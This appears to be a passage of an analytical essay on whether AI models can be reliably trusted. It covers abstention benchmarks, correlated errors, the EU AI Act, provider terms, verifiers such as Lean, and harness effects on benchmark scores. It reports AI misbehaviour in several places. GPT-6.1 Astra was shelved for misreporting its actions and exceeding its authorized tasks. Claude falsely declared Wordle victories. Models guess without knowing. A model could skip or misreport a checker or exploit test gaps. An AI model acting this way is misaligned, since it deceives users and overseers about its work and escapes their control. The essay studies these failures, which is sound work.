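| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% | Fell from 45% to 37% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of the wrong answers, so the models' outputs contain usable information about which answers are likely to be wrong. But it misses any mistake that a model makes the same way twice. It also lowered every model's accuracy, which gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason not to use it.

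Kalai and colleagues then stated the scoring rule in each question, a change they propose for existing benchmarks, so that the models could decide when a guess was worthwhile. Without the safeguard, all four models scored worse than they would have by always abstaining when the rule required at least 75% or 90% confidence. At the 90% threshold, more than one in ten of the answers they gave were therefore wrong. The models abstained more as the penalty for mistakes rose, but not enough. Telling a model the penalty doesn't fix the problem if the model can't judge well how likely it is to be right. The proposal ultimately depends on models getting better at this, and the experiment doesn't show that training on such questions would improve their judgment.

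More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2025), which created it, adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining, with 100 as a perfect score. Artificial Analysis reported that the best model scored 33 when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was new. A later edition of its leaderboard lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 48. Claude Fable 5.1's score changed from 43 to 46 between two editions, so small differences mean little.

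The scores reward both knowing the answer and declining to guess, and much of the progress seems to be in knowledge. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy at the time, 57%, but an overall score of only 20. It must therefore have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly and declined about 6%, which means it guessed about 86% of the time when it didn't know the answer. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* also noted that it acknowledged ignorance less often than its peers. Fable 5.1, with an accuracy of 68% and a score of 46, answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined about 10%, so it still guessed about 70% of the time when it didn't know.

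A low rate of guessing doesn't prove that a model is good either. In a September 2026 edition, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably knows few of the answers.

These benchmarks test whether a model can recall facts, which is a familiar task even when the model doesn't know the answer. Recognizing that a whole task has gone wrong is a different skill. *Putting AI agents through their paces on general tasks* (Perez-Cruz and Shin, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, tested this skill with Wordle, where the player has six attempts to guess a five-letter word. An early version of Claude that could operate a computer played 63 games. It won 17, correctly recognized four losses and falsely declared victory in the other 42. In some games it typed an invalid word, failed to delete it and carried on as if its later guesses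 had registered.

Perez-Cruz and Shin repeated the games with the chatbot version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, giving it clear pictures of the board and more detailed instructions. It won 34 and falsely declared victory in 16. The rules of the game were the same in both tests, so the ability to notice failure depended heavily on the setting. These models are from 2024 and much weaker than today's. But in the Princeton tests, even Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2026, was barely better than chance at telling its right answers to research questions from its wrong ones.

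None of this directly measures abstention on unanticipated tasks, and it would be hard to do so with a benchmark, because developers can train for the tasks once they know about them. The evidence suggests that leading models know more and make fewer false claims than they did a year ago, but still usually guess when they don't know. Nobody has shown that they have become better at recognizing their limits on new kinds of task.

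### People also fail irregularly

A defender of current models can object that people don't meet these conditions either. In 2013, Ashley Meyer and colleagues gave 118 doctors written cases to diagnose. The doctors were right on about 55% of the easier cases and 6% of the harder ones, yet their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. If patients reasonably trust doctors who recognize their limits this poorly, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

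Comparisons of error rates between people and models are of limited help, because few studies give both the same work. The 2023 paper on GAIA, the set of research questions in the Princeton tests, reported that people answered 92% correctly. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79%, but on only a subset of the questions. On obscure factual questions, the best models would probably beat almost anyone without access to a library. A model can therefore make fewer mistakes than a person on one kind of task and more on another, and neither result shows how the two will compare on a third.

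Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two advisers each have a 5% chance of being wrong, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p), with p = 0.05.

If two advisers each fail 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both fail together 0.25% of the time, so a second opinion is very valuable. That figure rises to about 3.1% if the correlation between their errors is 0.6, and to 5% if they always fail together. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents running the same model failed together so often that multiplying their individual failure rates was misleading. Doctors' errors are correlated too, because they share textbooks and habits, but a new illness that one doctor misreads will often reach another who doesn't. If millions of people consult the same model, its misreading could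 reach all of them before anyone notices, though the developer can also correct the mistake everywhere at once.

People's mistakes are also often easier to recognize. Someone who doesn't know what an abbreviation means will usually hesitate or ask where it came from. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, one answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another described an investment fund and the third named a type of group purchase. All were wrong. A specific answer from a person is normally some evidence of knowledge, because most people don't invent details at random. Readers who assume the same of a model will put the most trust in its specific answers, including invented ones that they should question.

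The objection therefore works against a demand for perfect self-knowledge, which the doctors in Meyer's study clearly lacked. But it doesn't show that models deserve the same trust as doctors, because patients rely on much more than a doctor's sense of her own limits. She can order a blood test, ask a colleague or see the patient again next week, and a regulator can take away her licence. Some of these safeguards could be applied to a model too, but people would then be trusting the model and its safeguards together, not the model alone.

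### Trust and mere reliance

Philosophers usually distinguish trusting someone from relying on them. In 1986, Annette Baier illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could tell the time by his daily walk. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never committed to keeping a schedule for them. Katherine Hawley argued in 2014 that trusting someone to do something involves believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to keep it.

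On these accounts, people can rely on a language model but can't trust it in the strict sense, because it has made no commitment that it could be blamed for breaking. Pan and colleagues give practical advice that is compatible with this view. They advise against treating an agent as a moral subject or as the party accountable for what it does. They recommend instructing it as carefully as one would a junior employee, but giving it as little authority as an untrusted computer account.

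Other philosophers use "trust" more broadly. C. Thi Nguyen argues that to trust something is to take an unquestioning attitude towards it, as a climber does towards a rope while thinking about the next hold. Someone who acts on a model's answers without checking them trusts it in this sense. That attitude would be justified if the model had what Carchidi calls a performance guarantee, which requires that a system work without regular human oversight.

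The critic's second premise, that only a performance guarantee can earn trust, can therefore be read as a claim about trust in a model or trust in its maker. Relying on a model without question does require strong evidence about its performance, and little such evidence exists for a new kind of task. Trust in the maker depends on what it has committed itself to, and those commitments can still apply to tasks nobody foresaw, just as a doctor who meets an unknown illness still owes her patient care and honesty.

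A company can be held to a similar commitment. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ruled that Air Canada was responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The passenger had good reason to expect the airline to stand by the information on its website. Such a commitment would not make a model's answers on new tasks more accurate, but it would give users someone to hold responsible. A company that markets a model for every purpose while warning people not to trust it blindly has promised them much less than the doctor does.

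## Guarantees obtained by narrowing the task or checking the output

A company that can't guarantee a model's performance on arbitrary tasks can still guarantee a system built with it. It can specify one intended use and test the model within that use, or it can run the model's outputs through a verifier and give users only those that pass.

### One intended use

Suppose a university wants a language model to decide whether applicants meet its published entry requirements. The supplier limits the system to undergraduate engineering courses and tests it on 3,000 past applications that staff have already decided, of which it gets 30 wrong. If future applications resemble the past ones, the supplier can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1.4%. It could not make the same claim about the underlying model's answers to whatever people might ask.

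EU law will require claims of roughly this kind, but only for high-risk systems, which under the AI Act include those used for university admissions and creditworthiness checks. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a provider can't measure the performance of a system that has no intended purpose.

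*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) concludes that a provider should at least measure accuracy both overall for the intended purpose and separately for the groups of people the system is intended to be used on. In the university example, suppose 300 of the 3,000 applicants have foreign school certificates and 24 of the 30 errors concern them. The error rate is then 1% for all applicants but 8% for those with foreign certificates.

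Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy. The provider chooses the metric, and the Act allows some remaining risk if it is acceptable. Nolte and colleagues also point out that the Act never defines "consistent". They suggest it could mean low variance in accuracy over time, but some variation is unavoidable and the tolerable amount depends on the use. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details, and a provider that follows an officially approved standard will be presumed to comply.

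Even a good test of a system in a fixed use can go out of date. If a hospital buys a new X-ray machine, its diagnostic system may receive different images. A system's own decisions can also change its later inputs, for example if applicants learn which phrases the admissions system accepts. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers may have to deal with such feedback loops even when a system doesn't learn after release, because the loops can lower its accuracy.

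None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law that amends the AI Act, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as admissions and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

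The Act's duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, mainly concern documentation. Makers of the most powerful models must also evaluate and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. The Act therefore sets no accuracy requirement for a general-purpose model until someone builds it into a high-risk system or offers it for a high-risk use.

A system built on a general-purpose model can itself be narrow. Under *Recital 100* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, such a system counts as general-purpose if the model enables it to serve a variety of purposes. The admissions system serves only one. Narrowing the product in this way lets its supplier make a testable claim about it, although the model inside is unchanged.

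### What providers promise

A customer who buys access to a model for no fixed use gets few promises about accuracy. Under OpenAI's terms of use, users accept that output may be inaccurate and must evaluate it for their own use, with human review where appropriate. They may not use output about a person to make decisions with a legal or material impact, such as decisions about credit, education or employment. This restriction excludes many of the uses for which Article 15 will require accuracy.

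OpenAI's *Business terms* make customers solely responsible for checking that output is accurate and suitable. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), an entry in a database that tracks such documents, quotes an international version of OpenAI's consumer terms from March 2026. Those terms offer the services "as is" and without warranties, except where the law doesn't allow warranties to be excluded. OpenAI's *Service terms* also exclude any warranty that features still in testing will be error-free.

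Plenty of ordinary software comes without a warranty, so these clauses alone don't show that a model is unreliable. OpenAI's terms also make users responsible for reviewing output, which is more telling because a guarantee in Carchidi's sense would make regular human oversight unnecessary.

A company can still hold a model to a standard that it doesn't promise to customers. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model failed in some internal tests to disclose accurately what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking for further instructions.

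Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

OpenAI held back a more capable model because it was less dependable, which counts against Carchidi's view that the industry puts capability ahead of reliability. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and can change both, so the decision gives customers nothing they could enforce. The reported failures also concerned the model's conduct more than whether its answers were right.

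A guarantee based on a fixed use holds only if the system stays within that use. If the admissions system started emailing applicants to ask for missing documents, its error rate on 3,000 past decisions would not measure the quality of those emails.

### A model that proposes and a checker that decides

A verifier allows a supplier to use an unreliable model without passing on all its mistakes. The procedure is as follows.

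1. Someone writes a specification that a program can check.
2. The model proposes an output.
3. The checker compares the output with the specification and accepts or rejects it.
4. The user receives an accepted output. After a rejection, the model tries again, often with an explanation of what was wrong, until it succeeds or reaches a limit on attempts.

For a block-stacking plan, the checker starts with the initial arrangement and follows the plan one action at a time. If the next action is to pick up block C, it confirms that the hand is empty and that nothing is on top of C, then updates the arrangement. It rejects the plan at the first impossible action, or at the end if the plan has not reached the goal. Because it doesn't have to search for a plan, it can quickly check one with 1,000 steps even if finding it took hours. Any plan that passes is as valid as one from Fast Downward, whichever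 model wrote it.

The value of a checker depends heavily on how often it accepts bad work. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, a the chance that the checker accepts a correct attempt, and f the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

If f is zero, every accepted output is correct, however poor the model is. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten needs ten attempts on average, but the user never sees the failures.

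Now suppose the checker accepts all correct attempts and 1% of incorrect ones. If the model is right 10% of the time, about 92% of accepted outputs are correct. If the model is right 1% of the time, only about 50% are. Retrying until the checker accepts an output doesn't raise this share, because each extra attempt is another chance to accept a wrong one. A checker that rarely accepts wrong outputs may therefore be good enough for easy tasks but nearly useless for hard ones.

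### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics has some of the strictest checkers. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from accepted rules, definitions and earlier results. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the proof's author, whether a person or a model.

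In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra. According to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized every argument in Lean. On 6 October, OpenAI published another collection, from a model it has not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems.

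Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the October collection have been formalized in Lean. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof, and it revised 14 others. It had warned that some of the unformalized results could contain problems.

For those results, readers have to rely on human referees, who can take months or years to check a major proof and sometimes miss errors. Their chance of accepting an incorrect proof, f, is therefore above zero, while the Lean kernel's is almost zero for proofs of the formal statement it receives.

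A successful check doesn't establish that a result is new or important, or how the proof was found. A Lean proof could be valid even if people had helped a great deal. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

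The most important limit is that Lean checks the statement someone wrote, which may differ from the one they meant. For example, the natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 when working with them. Someone who wants to state that two natural numbers a and b are equal might write a − b = 0, but in Lean this means only that a is no larger than b. The kernel would accept a correct proof of that weaker claim.

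Such mistakes occur in practice. Lean Reservoir's *Formal Conjectures*, the catalogue page for a Google DeepMind collection of mathematical statements in Lean, invites contributors to report and correct faulty formalizations. Someone who understands the problem therefore still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually far less work than checking a long proof, but having a computer check the proof doesn't replace it.

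### When the checker is wrong

Most software has no formal specification, so developers check it with tests. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from bug reports in open-source projects. A model changes the code to fix the bug, and it succeeds if the changed code passes a set of tests.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That is 82 problems, or about a sixth of the whole benchmark. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, also reviewed the benchmark and rated it "Flawed" in September.

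A test can reject correct code if, for example, it requires a function name that the bug report never mentions. In the formula above, this lowers a, the chance of accepting correct work. A firm that used such tests as a verifier would throw away good solutions, and if the tests also accepted some bad ones, a smaller share of the accepted solutions would be correct. If a model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1% of incorrect solutions, lowering a from 1 to 0.5 cuts that share from about 92% to about 85%.

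OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Faulty tests that require the function name used in the original fix can therefore favour a model that memorised the fix over one that solves the problem independently.

Some incorrect programs pass all their tests, because the tests cover only a limited number of inputs. A model trained to pass the tests may learn to exploit gaps in that coverage.

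### Whether guarantees need explicit reasoning components

Carchidi suspects that machine learning alone can't fix the reliability problem. In an opinion he calls "highly biased", he writes that models seem to need some deep integration of neural and symbolic techniques, a view known as the neuro-symbolic position. Symbolic programs, such as a planner or the Lean kernel, apply explicit rules to explicit statements, whereas a neural network's knowledge is spread across its parameters.

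Marcus, who holds a similar view, argued in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had accidentally vindicated it by relying on symbolic tools such as code interpreters. A defender of current models can use the same facts to argue that the problem is already solved, because a language model that can call a calculator, a planner or Lean has access to explicit reasoning without a new architecture.

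A result from July 2025 weakens Marcus's argument as a claim about capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, without using code or other tools. The model could do the mathematics without a symbolic component, but nobody could rely on its proofs until three former Olympiad winners had graded them.

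A model that is free to call a checker can skip it, give it the wrong problem or misreport the result, much as GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported its own actions. A guarantee therefore requires ordinary software, rather than the model, to check every output and withhold any that fail.

The neuro-symbolic position is therefore right about the importance of explicit rules, since the strongest guarantees for planning and mathematics come from programs that apply them. But those programs can run outside the model. A Lean proof is equally valid whether a neural network, a symbolic program or a person wrote it, so this evidence doesn't support Carchidi's stronger claim that symbolic techniques must be deeply integrated in the model's architecture.

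### One model, two scores

A guarantee that depends on a checker applies to the whole system, including the software that runs the check. Performance in general also depends on the surrounding software, sometimes to a surprising degree, as with GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. A player gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by acting. Scores depend on how few actions the player needs as well as whether it finishes, so they are not simple success rates.

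ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

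| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did far better in OpenAI's harness with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. It was also cheaper to run in OpenAI's harness at every setting. In July, OpenAI had reported a similar effect in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where preserving reasoning and condensing conversations greatly improved the results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

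A change of harness can easily look like progress in the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

A firm that builds Astra into its own software can't assume that either figure will hold there, even for similar games. The same is true of a success rate measured on contracts or customer requests. This is a good reason for the AI Act to impose accuracy duties on systems instead of models. Nolte and colleagues interpret Article 15 as requiring providers to assess each component and then combine the results to assess the whole system.

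A model can also write some of the surrounding software. In a separate experiment where Astra could run code, it wrote a library of programs for a maze game with guards, including one that compared its predictions with what happened. These programs are explicit reasoning components, but because Astra wrote them, a misunderstanding could affect them too. The comparison with the game is more trustworthy because the game determines what happens.

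### Tasks without a specification

Verification can provide a guarantee over an open-ended set of tasks, including ones nobody anticipated, as long as every task comes with a specification. For example, the Lean kernel can check a proof of any formally stated theorem, so its developers didn't need to know which theorems OpenAI's model would later try to prove.

For most requests, a program can check only part of what the user wants, so passing the checks rules out certain mistakes but doesn't guarantee a good result. A couple planning a wedding can specify a budget, a guest limit and a rule that no two events overlap. A program can check all three, but not whether the guests will enjoy the day. Similarly, a program can confirm that every clause quoted in a contract summary appears in the contract, but not that the summary includes the decisive clause.

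A model could write the specification, but the user would have to understand it well enough to notice a mistake, and many users couldn't. A second language model could check the output without a specification. It may catch many errors, but its rate of accepting wrong outputs on new kinds of task is unknown, and it may misinterpret a task in the same way as the first model.

If a system withholds every output that a program cannot check, everything it delivers meets a specification, but it will refuse requests for wedding speeches, advice and most summaries. Such a system is hard to call general-purpose in the ordinary sense, even though it can prove theorems in many branches of mathematics.

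The system could instead deliver every output and mark which ones passed a check and what the check covered. It would handle the same range of tasks as the model, and users would know which answers carry a guarantee. But the guarantee would cover only the checked properties, and users would still have to decide whether to trust the model on unchecked answers.
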